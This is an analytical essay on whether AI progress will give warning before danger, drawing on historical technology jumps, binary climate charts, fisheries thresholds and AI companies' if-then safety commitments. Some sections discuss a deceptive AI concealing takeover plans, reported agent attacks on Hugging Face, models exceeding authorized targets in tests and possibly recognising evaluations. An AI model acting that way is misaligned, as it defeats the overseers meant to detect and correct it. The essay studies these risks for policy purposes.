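The history of other technologies gives some idea of how common large jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured a jump by how many years earlier it came than it would have at the previous rate of progress. If a record of 600 had been rising by 2 a year, it would have taken 100 years to reach 800. Reaching 800 in 5 years would be a jump of 95 years.

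AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps, spread over 20 of the trends, that each equaled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Of these, 39 exceeded a hundred years. Patchy data may explain many of the jumps, since only 20 of the 88 clearly departed from the earlier trend. The researchers also picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so their figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and includes a guess that about 4 of them would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard for large, clear jumps.

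These results suggest a heavy tail. Under the model's Pareto distribution, a tenth of the jumps of more than ten years would also exceed a hundred years, but the actual share was 44%. However, a jump measured in years looks enormous if earlier progress was slow, so it is easier to compare the sizes with the model in doublings. The figures for the six jumps below come from AI Impacts and from *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), which summarizes the same research.

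| Jump | Improvement on what came before | Doublings | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC (height) | 13 to 62.5 meters | 2.3 | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s (ship's weight) | About 5 times | 2.3 | About 400 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 (speed) | About 4 times | 2 | 351 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 (power per weight of explosive) | About 2,250 times | 11 | About 7,000 |
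| Intercontinental missile, 1957 (speed) | About 35 times | 5 | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 (highest temperature at which a material loses all electrical resistance) | About 3 times | 1.6 | 140 |

Five of these jumps reach two doublings. A margin of six would have contained four of them, and a margin of three would have contained three. But they are among the largest jumps the researchers found, so they can't show how often a typical technology jumps.

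Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the trend people expected. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size was growing linearly or exponentially. If growth was accelerating faster than that, as naval records suggest, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead. AI progress may be accelerating too, in which case a model that looks like a jump could fit the faster trend.

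AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image labeling when the neural network AlexNet made its famous advance. These findings offer limited reassurance because ten years is a very coarse measure for today's AI. At four-month doublings, an alarming jump of two doublings equals only eight months of progress. Grace found chess progress so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend stood out. At the recent rate, four years of progress would be twelve doublings, twice the larger margin in the model.

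### Jumps in AI since 2024

Smaller jumps are visible in recent data. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The record on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, in a nearly straight line. The two largest steps came at the start of that period, when OpenAI released o1-mini and then o1, early reasoning models that work through a problem at length before they answer. They raised the record by 6.6 and 6.0 points. Each step equals about a year of progress at the earlier rate of 6 points a year, or five to six months at the newer rate. From January 2025 to June 2026, no new record added much more than 3 points.

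Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves against four measures of progress. On three, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. In that fit, reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the jump is not certain. The three measures are also weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had little data from before reasoning models.

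If this was a jump, it did not alarm the public. Concern about extinction in YouGov's polls was at its lowest in late 2024 and early 2025. If 14 points on the index correspond to three doublings, or one year's progress, the larger of the two steps was about 1.4 doublings. It may therefore take a larger jump than that to alarm most people, unless it comes with a product or an accident that they notice.

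Scores rose more dramatically in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. The best model scored about 0.5% at the benchmark's release in March. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard software and 99.9% with software that let it reuse its earlier reasoning. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

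Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard software, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that software. In the more generous setup, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that similar changes could triple an existing model's score. A better setup can therefore look like a jump in capability, although it can also reveal ability that earlier tests missed.

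Part of the rise is real. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, in a comment that OpenAI published with the model, called Astra's performance a "meaningful step change". But Claude Opus 5 had scored about 30% in July, so the record on the standard software roughly doubled in six weeks. That is very fast for one benchmark, but scores often rise steeply once models have the skills a test requires, even if those skills have grown steadily.

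### Sudden danger from gradual progress

A danger can likewise appear suddenly without a jump in the abilities behind it. Grace uses this idea to explain why the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped fourfold in a day when a plane first flew across. The Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But planes kept getting faster for another sixteen years before they could fly that far.

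Missiles were bound to produce a jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, because a missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to reach the other side unpowered, far faster than any plane of the 1950s. Someone could have predicted this from the speed and range of rockets, but not from the crossing record alone.

The result of a contest can also change faster than the underlying skill. Chess programs have gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades. By the standard rating formula, a player who scores 90% against a program is 382 points stronger, so at that rate the program needs about 15 years to score 90% against the player. In one account, this reversal took only ten years. One side therefore won easily for most of the contest's history, with a fairly short period of real competition in between.

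For AI, the change could be faster still. On the illustrative success curve used earlier for users' tasks, a model's chance of completing a given task rises from 1% to 50% over 6.6 doublings, or about 27 months at the recent rate. Suppose a takeover requires four skills, such as hacking, persuasion, designing viruses and AI research. If they are equally hard and independent, the model's chance of succeeding at all four rises from 1% to 50% in only 3.5 doublings, or 14 months.

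Dangerous skills might arrive at different times, so people could study the first ones while AI was still too weak to take over. That would help less if one skill lagged far behind, because the others would be highly developed by the time it arrived. If AI skills tend to improve together, an overall index predicts danger better, but people are less likely to see one dangerous skill on its own first.

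In one recent example, American cybersecurity agencies said on 2 December 2026 that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Experts cited by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to change over quickly.

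This was a warning without a disaster, and officials and companies acted on it. The warning worked because the developers made the discoveries first and reported them. The remedy will take much longer than the warning did. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that the upgrades aren't always easy, cheap or quick, and that hostile governments are already collecting encrypted data to read later. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, concludes more broadly that AI will gain abilities nobody had considered, and that the consequences could be worse if American companies' closed models had no large lead.

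### Whether a deceptive AI would give any sign

The model of survivable jumps depends on people being able to see how capable AI is. An AI that wanted to take control might hide its intentions until it could succeed. Similarly, a crew planning a mutiny may gradually grow in numbers and anger while the captain sees nothing, because sailors competent enough to win are also competent enough to keep quiet until they are ready. An AI would need to be able to take over, deceive people, and judge whether a takeover would work. If it becomes good at deception and judgment first, its first attempt is likely to succeed, even if all its abilities have improved smoothly.

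People who expect warnings reply that humans deceive one another at every level of skill and often get caught, so AI systems should get caught in small deceptions before they can manage large ones. In an online exchange about the mutiny example, one AI safety researcher estimated the chances of seeing various warnings. He assumed that capability would not jump and that developers would not have solved the problem by the time AI systems could deliberately do that much damage.

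| Warning | Example | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly to a company's reputation | A digital assistant lies about being unable to use a scheduling tool | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI that runs a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage that would be huge news | An AI blows up a building after hiding its plans from everyone | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | | 20% |

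These are one person's guesses about harmful events, so they don't show whether an alarming jump would be survivable. Another participant expected no real-world warning of deception. Even the more optimistic researcher thought a failed takeover unlikely, so the two sides mainly disagreed about whether lesser events would make people much more careful or only moderately more careful.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits at least the second row, since breaking into a company's computers is a crime. It supports the prediction that AI systems will misbehave visibly before they can do irreversible harm. But people catch only the systems that hide badly or do not try to hide, so a record of caught systems cannot show how many capable ones have escaped notice.

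Better test results are hard to interpret for the same reason. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's score could mean that it respects limits better or that it is better at recognizing a test. In OpenAI's internal tests, the later GPT-6.1 Astra still exceeded its authorized tasks.

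In the model, concealment makes a jump look smaller than it was, so people are less likely to become alarmed, and they overestimate their margin.

### Whether progress would pause after a jump

A jump might bring forward progress that would otherwise have come over the following months. If capability then stayed level until the old trend caught up, people would still have the 24 months they started with, even after a jump of two doublings. If growth continued at its old rate after the jump, they would have 16 months, as in the original example. If growth became twice as fast, they would have 8.

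Progress paused after some past technological jumps and sped up after others. After the great pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern*. But the record temperature for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at least once, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The trends contained 88 jumps in total, so many jumps may have had no such effect.

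AI has so far shown more sign of acceleration. If growth sped up two- or threefold after an alarming jump, as Epoch found with reasoning models, the 16 months would shrink to between 5 and 8 months. The companies also didn't stop for long after Astra's rise on ARC-AGI-3. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index. By early December, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi found more intelligent than its predecessors but in many ways less useful.

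### Early jumps and late ones

If an alarming jump has to happen, there is a good case for having it early. With a doubling every four months, ordinary progress uses up three doublings of the margin each year, so a margin of six falls to three. The two rows of the first table therefore also show the same jump happening now and a year from now. People may also be less used to AI now, and less dependent on it, than they will be later. Some people oppose pausing AI development today because they think weaker systems will provide the warnings needed to agree on a pause later.

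However, a jump of two doublings also brings the loss of control eight months closer, unless progress pauses afterward. Suppose the margin is six doublings, or 24 months, and an effective response takes a year. After the jump, people have 16 months left, which is enough time to respond. Without the jump, they can still respond in time if they become alarmed within the next twelve months. The jump therefore helps only if they would otherwise have stayed calm for longer than that. They might not have, because pressure can build without a jump, as it did in Groningen.

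The opposing view is that any jump large enough to bring an adequate response would come too late or, in the model's terms, that a is larger than M. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down at the last moment. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no clearly alarming behavior while AI is still weak enough to be safe. Any clear disaster would then come from a much weaker AI, and people might respond by building a smarter one to prevent a repeat.

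According to the page, surviving a failure also doesn't guarantee that people will learn how to prevent the next one. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes and redesign it. AI developers usually retrain a model until the bad behavior becomes rare, without knowing exactly what caused it. If they don't understand the cause of a failure, the time left after a jump may have to cover years of basic research as well as political negotiations.

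The claim that nothing alarming will happen while AI is still controllable looks too strong after 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the encryption discoveries prompted officials to respond before anyone reported harm. People were still in control in both cases, but neither event stopped companies from releasing more capable models. An event alarming enough to make people restrain AI could therefore still come only after they have lost control of it.

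## How fixed reference points and thresholds counter a shifting baseline

People can counter a shifting baseline without waiting for an event that frightens them. They can present gradual change in a form that is easier to notice, and decide in advance what to do when it reaches a certain point. Psychologists have tested the first idea on climate data, and fisheries managers have used the second for more than twenty years.

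### Frozen lakes and winter temperatures

The lake in Princeton, New Jersey, no longer freezes reliably, though the town has not had dramatic floods or wildfires. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, Grace Liu learned as a student there that skating on the lake had declined steeply over a century and that long-term residents felt the loss. She and her colleagues wondered whether people notice warming more easily when they see it as a series of yes-or-no events.

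In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues recruited 799 Americans and analyzed answers from 766. Each person saw one graph covering about 80 winters in a fictional town. Half saw each winter's average temperature, and half saw only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers made the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends, then asked participants for ratings from 1 to 10.

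| What people rated | Temperature graph | Lake graph |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of climate change on the town | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Change in temperature | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Change in how often the lake froze | 6.4 | 7.5 |

People who saw only a graph of the lake's history rated the town's warming higher than people who saw the actual temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, a moderate effect. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the lake graph would give the higher rating about 61% of the time.

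The result held when the researchers added a trend line to the temperature graph, so people had not simply missed the trend. It also held for 247 people who saw records from five real lakes (7.8 compared with 6.7).

### Why a steady trend can look sudden

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 398 participants whether the data contained a point of pronounced change. Of those who saw a lake graph, 73% said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year. No such point existed, because the researchers had generated all the data with a constant rate of change.

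To explain this, they built a Bayesian model that calculates, for each year i, how probable it is that the data changed there:

P(change at i | data) ∝ P(data | change at i) × P(change at i).

The last term is the same for every year because the model starts by treating each year as equally likely to be the one after which the change occurred. For the lake, the model assumes one chance of freezing up to year i and another afterward. For temperatures, it assumes one average up to year i and another afterward, with the same variation around both.

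Because temperatures vary from winter to winter, a slightly warm winter fits either average, so the model treats much of a slow drift as noise and spreads its probability over many years. Yes-or-no data have no separate allowance for noise, because the chance of freezing also determines how much the results should vary. So the model can account for more and more unfrozen winters only by changing that chance. When the researchers set the assumed variance of the temperatures 2.6 times too low, the model began to single out particular years in the temperature data too.

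The model assumes that one sudden change took place, with only its date unknown, and doesn't allow for gradual drift. It therefore helps explain why people agree on a year, but not why they believe a sudden change happened at all.

The illusion may also explain only a small part of the effect. People who saw a sudden change rated the town as more affected than people who did not (7.65 compared with 6.7). Liu and colleagues' subgroup averages imply that lake viewers gave ratings about 0.8 points higher overall than temperature viewers, and the 17-percentage-point difference in how many saw a sudden change would account for only about a fifth of that gap. A yes-or-no graph is also easier to read, and losing a skating lake is sadder than a rise in average temperature. When the researchers relabeled the same lake data as winters above or below 29 °F, ratings fell when the trend was weak but stayed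 about the same when it was clear.

### Whether the impression is honest

Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people." He argues that both graphs show real data with equivalent trends, and that nobody has left anything out. The temperature graph isn't neutral either, since more than half of its viewers also saw a sudden change that wasn't there.

Still, someone who chooses the lake graph because viewers will think the change was sudden is relying on their mistake. A fair test is whether anything happens at the chosen line. A lake's freezing record meets that test because people in the town can skate only when the ice will hold them. Somebody who tried twenty cutoffs and picked 29.4 °F because it looked the most frightening would be charting a line where nothing in particular happens. Showing both graphs and stating that the warming was steady would remove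 most of the objection, though it might also remove some of the effect.

Participants saw eighty years of data in one sitting, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone acted on it afterward. People who live for ten years beside a lake that no longer freezes may come to find it as normal as a warm March.

### Yes-or-no milestones for AI

A comparable chart for AI would use a fixed set of tasks and show whether the best available model can do each one. The time horizons that Lee lists are enough for a simple version, showing whether a model was likely to complete a software task of a given length at least half the time.

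| Length of task for a human expert | GPT-4 (March 2023) | o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 hour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8 hours | No | No | No | Yes |
| 40 hours | No | No | No | No |

Someone who saw only the third row might conclude that AI made a leap in early 2026. The whole table shows the steady progress better, and readers can still see what has changed since 2023 without understanding exponential growth. But the table hides uncertainty. At the low end of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, the "yes" for an eight-hour task would be a "no". A row also shows no further progress after its first "yes", so whoever maintains the table has to add harder tasks before models complete the existing ones.

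Milestones can also be set retroactively. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online essay, proposes acting as if people had set conditions for a pause in 2020. Its examples include an AI that appears to deceive its developers, one that breaks out of containment in a toy test, and one with some ability to act as an agent. AI systems have since met or nearly met all of these conditions, so the essay concludes that companies should pause. This is a useful way to recover an old baseline, but the essay's author chose the conditions knowing that AI had roughly met them, and "some" ability to act as an agent is a matter of degree. Conditions that people wrote down in 2020 would be much stronger evidence of what they considered unacceptable then.

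### How fisheries managers fix the catch in advance

People can read the same clear chart and still disagree about what to do. Fisheries managers try to agree in advance by adopting a harvest strategy, which The Pew Charitable Trusts (2023) compares to agreeing on the rules before playing a game. They choose fixed values for the size of the stock, called reference points, which usually include a target and a limit below which the stock is in trouble. They then use a harvest control rule to set the permitted catch from each new estimate of the stock. California law requires a recovery plan once a stock falls below its limit, according to the California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Harvest Control Rules*.

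Suppose a fish stock of a million tonnes shrinks by 15% a year. A manager who acts only when the stock falls 20% in a year will never act, while one who must close the fishery when the stock falls to 150,000 tonnes will do so in the twelfth year. If the rule also ties the catch to the size of the stock, the second manager will have cut the catch every year until then.

The rule for Pacific sardine works this way. The Federal Register, where the American government publishes its regulations, gives the formula as

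catch = (biomass − cutoff) × fraction × distribution.

Biomass is the estimated weight of sardines at least a year old, and the cutoff is 150,000 tonnes. The fraction is the share of the biomass above the cutoff that fishers may take, which the Federal Register's *Fishery conservation and management* put at 5 to 15% in 2004. Distribution is the share of the stock in American waters, about 87%.

| Season | Estimated stock (tonnes) | Excess over the cutoff | Permitted catch in the main fishery |
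|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 988,385 | 838,385 | 109,409 |
| 2014–15 | 369,506 | 219,506 | about 28,600 if the fraction was 15% |
| 2015–16 | 96,688 | None | 0 |

With a fraction of 15%, the formula reproduces the 2012 limit exactly. The stock fell by 63% between the first two rows, but at the same fraction the catch would fall by 74%, because the rule applies the fraction only to the fish above the cutoff. This reduction doesn't depend on anyone being alarmed, but the Canadian government was free to set its cod quota above what its scientists advised.

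### How the stocks have fared

The rule stopped the main sardine fishery while some fish were left, but it did not bring the stock back. Ten years later, NOAA Fisheries' *2025–2026 Annual Specifications and Management Measures for Pacific Sardine* (2025) kept most directed fishing closed. Under the recovery plan in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Coastal Pelagic Species Fishery Management Plan Sardine Excerpts* (2026), it stays closed until the stock reaches 150,000 tonnes. Sardine numbers depend heavily on ocean conditions, which a catch limit can't change.

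Results for American fisheries as a whole are better but mixed. NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* counts 51 stocks recovered since 2000. *Drifting Off Course* (2026), by the campaign group Ocean Conservancy, puts the total at 52 by 2025 but notes that 42 stocks were still overfished. It also cites a government analysis in which 65% of stocks with recovery plans were flat or shrinking. Some analyses find that scientifically assessed stocks worldwide have, on average, reached their targets. *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain* (Britten, Duarte and Worm, 2021) warns that this conclusion depends on how researchers average very different stocks.

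These figures can't isolate the effect of control rules, because managers of North American groundfish use other tactics too. Melnychuk, Banobi and Hilborn (2013), in *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives*, list five, including marine reserves and individual quotas. *Harvest strategies for climate-resilient fisheries*, a simulation study, offers a more direct comparison. It found that when a stock's productivity changes, a fixed rule linked to its size usually does only slightly worse than one that managers keep updating, while ignoring its size does much worse. A somewhat outdated rule may therefore still be far better than none, although the gap between fixed and updated rules was larger for unproductive stocks.

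### The parts of a precommitted threshold

The sardine cutoff is a precommitted threshold, a measurable level that people set before they reach it and tie to a stated action. Such a threshold has six parts, and imagining the sardine rule without each one shows why that part is needed.

Fishers and officials need an agreed measure, or they would argue every year about whether sardines were scarce. They also need a fixed value, because otherwise they could compare the stock with last year's and find little wrong. The rule also needs a safety margin, because estimates can be wrong and a stock can keep falling after fishing stops. The government classes sardines as overfished below 50,000 tonnes, so it closes the fishery when the stock falls to three times that level. The Federal Register's *Amendment 18 to the Coastal Pelagic Species Fishery Management Plan* calls this a very precautionary step.

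If managers had not specified the action, crossing the line would only start a debate about what to do. Someone must also be responsible for applying the rule, in this case the federal fisheries service, on the advice of a regional council. Finally, revising the rule has to be difficult, or managers could lower the cutoff whenever the stock approached it. The council can propose changes, but only through a formal public review. Its *Joint Report to Review Management Provisions for Pacific Sardine* (2026) covers both the fraction and the cutoff.

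### If-then commitments

The AI version of such a rule is an if-then commitment. If an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must delay releasing or developing it until certain protections are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A developer whose model can do this may release it only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely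 to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

| Part | Pacific sardine | Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Estimated stock | Tests of how much a model helps novices |
| Fixed value | 150,000 tonnes | A substantial chance of success |
| Safety margin | Three times the overfished level | Act when tests suggest the capability is near |
| Action | Close the main fishery | Add protections, or hold the model back |
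| Decision-maker | Federal fisheries service | The developer, and later perhaps a regulator |
| Cost of revision | Formal public review | Embarrassment, unless the law requires more |

People who disagree about AI can accept the same commitment to add protections if a model reaches a specified capability. Someone who expects that capability next year thinks the protections will come soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the developer will only have to run some tests. Neither has to be alarmed today to agree, which makes the commitment attractive if gradual progress never produces alarm.

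The safety margin would have to be much wider than the threefold margin for sardines. If danger doubles every four months, like AI's time horizon, a threefold margin would last just over six months. If protections take a year to build, developers would have to start building them at an eighth of the dangerous level, or at about an eighteenth if the measurement could also be off by a factor of 2.3, as METR's horizons could be.

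*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which calls for governments to adopt such commitments together, raises the objection that countries may race to the edge of danger and hope they can stop there. A threshold can indeed make everything below it look permitted. Setting the threshold well below the point of danger reduces this risk, but only if governments know roughly where that point is.

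Karnofsky also says that if-then commitments work poorly for some risks, especially harm that builds up through many small incidents. For example, there is no obvious tripwire for the loneliness or dependence that a chatbot might gradually cause.

### How each part can fail

A test can saturate, meaning that models score so well on it that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. Developers mostly use tests that are easier than the dangerous task, since nobody can run a trial in which novices release real weapons. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Anthropic (2026) reported that its biology tests had reached this point. Its models passed most of the quick tests, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the results came in.

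Measurement can also stop, which leaves a control rule without the current estimate it needs. The law requires an annual report to Congress on American fish stocks, normally in the spring, but Ocean Conservancy's *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood* (2025) noted that the 2024 edition had not appeared by the end of October 2025.

People can still change a reference point that is meant to be fixed. According to the Global Seafood Alliance's *Report highlights successful fisheries management in U.S. waters*, officials counted two more American stocks as rebuilt in 2022, but one of them qualified because its reference points had changed. The change may have been scientifically sound, since new data can show that an old target was wrong. But a reader who sees only the total can't tell whether the fish recovered or the target changed. The same doubt arises whenever an AI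 company rewrites a threshold that its models are approaching.

The people who apply a threshold may also gain by waiting. New Zealand's fisheries ministry, in MPI's *Operational Guidelines for Harvest Strategy Standard* (2011), blames most of the world's fishing problems on the need to maximize current catches for immediate income. For an AI company, let p be the probability that its model has crossed the line, C the cost of declaring this, and L the loss the company would suffer if it stayed silent about a real crossing. It gains by declaring only if

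p > C / L.

If C is 10 and L is 20, the company should wait until p passes 50%. But if a dangerous model would do 1,000 in total harm, nearly all of it to other people, society would want the company to act once p passed 1%. When p is between 1% and 50%, an honest company and a self-interested one would read the same test results differently.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewriting of its safety policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because crossing the next thresholds could have forced the company to pause alone. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also see an incentive not to declare that a threshold has been crossed, and point out that the company still largely assesses its own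 work. Outside evaluators with the power to make that declaration would have less reason to delay it.

The sardine rule suggests another remedy, which is to tighten limits gradually. The permitted catch shrinks steadily as the stock approaches the cutoff, so nobody gains much by exaggerating the stock slightly. At 300,000 tonnes, overestimating it by 1% raises the permitted catch by only 2%. If fishers could instead take their full catch at 150,001 tonnes and nothing at 149,999, they would fight over every estimate near the cutoff. Many if-then commitments change this abruptly, with few restrictions below the threshold and a possible halt above it. Developers or regulators could phase in restrictions instead, for example by requiring a longer outside review and tighter limits on access with each doubling of capability. They would still need a point at which development stops, but stopping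 would be a smaller change because restrictions would already be tight.

The most difficult question is how hard a threshold should be to revise. Karnofsky argues that strict promises about an unpredictable technology can commit a company to the wrong protections, and that a company that pauses alone on ambiguous evidence may appear to be raising a false alarm. He favors goals that are ambitious but achievable. His job gives him an interest in this conclusion, but the problem is real, because nobody can correct the mistakes in a rule that can't be changed. Still, a threshold that a developer can change at any time is little better than a moving baseline. One compromise would be to let developers revise a threshold only before they test a new model, and to publish both versions, so that nobody could change the threshold after seeing whether the model had crossed it.

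## How well AI developers' and regulators' thresholds have held

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both contained if-then commitments tied to dangerous capabilities. Models have since reached some of those capabilities, or come close enough that their developer could not rule out that they had. In each case we can ask whether the model crossed the threshold, whether the company did what it had promised, and whether it changed the promise first.

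### Anthropic's early versions

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. The quoted sentence does not make the pause conditional on what competitors do.

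When Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six and admitted several lapses under the old policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. In one domain, its tests were not designed to establish the old policy's sixfold safety margin, because Anthropic had no way to predict such margins confidently. The delay was minor, but without a reliable margin a company may learn that a model is dangerous only after training it.

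The first serious test came in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, so it added the protections its policy required. But eight days before the release, version 2.2 of the policy had removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard. Anthropic called the change minor, and it may have been, but it lowered a standard the company was about to have to meet. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also later disclosed an eleven-month gap in the protections' classifiers (the software that screens for dangerous requests) that it had not noticed earlier.

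Another threshold, which had two levels, concerned AI that could do AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what its policy required once a model crossed the threshold, and two weeks later it replaced the policy.

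### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer required the company to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. It included an appendix on competitors, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them. The new version also introduced published safety goals and regular Risk Reports covering all of Anthropic's released models.

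Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was that pausing alone could backfire. It argued that if one company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited increased competition and a lack of effective regulation.

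According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause puts a company at a disadvantage mainly when rivals keep going, so a company that withdraws it for that reason does so in the case where it matters most. But keeping the promise would be a mistake if pausing alone would make the world less safe. That depends on whether rivals would also pause, and no leading developer has paused long enough to find out.

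The competitor condition has a weakness even if Anthropic is right about lone pauses. If two companies are level and each will pause only when well ahead, neither will pause, however dangerous their models become.

### A threshold whose baseline moved

Anthropic's research threshold has long referred to two years of AI progress happening in one. In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic estimated that effective computing power, which adjusts for better training methods, had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, two years of growth would be roughly a thousandfold increase. Version 3.0 still referred to 2018–2024, and in version 3.1 Anthropic clarified that the threshold meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

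By November 2026 the policy used a different baseline. It compared current progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress the company had seen without such help (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

Epoch AI's index of capabilities shows how much the choice of baseline could matter. Doubling the index's growth rate from before reasoning models gives a threshold of 12 points a year, which the field has already passed, while doubling the rate since then gives 28. Anthropic was fairly confident that its 2025 speedup had causes other than AI, so the faster period could count toward the new baseline. This change shifts the baseline, although there is a good argument for it. The threshold is meant to detect AI speeding up its own development, and hiring or extra chips can also speed up progress.

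In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration in progress at less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Using the private version of the report, METR calculated that progress had sped up 1.97-fold, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

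Anthropic then changed its position in documents for investors. On 2 November it said it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterward. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, so securities law may have encouraged a disclosure that the policy alone did not.

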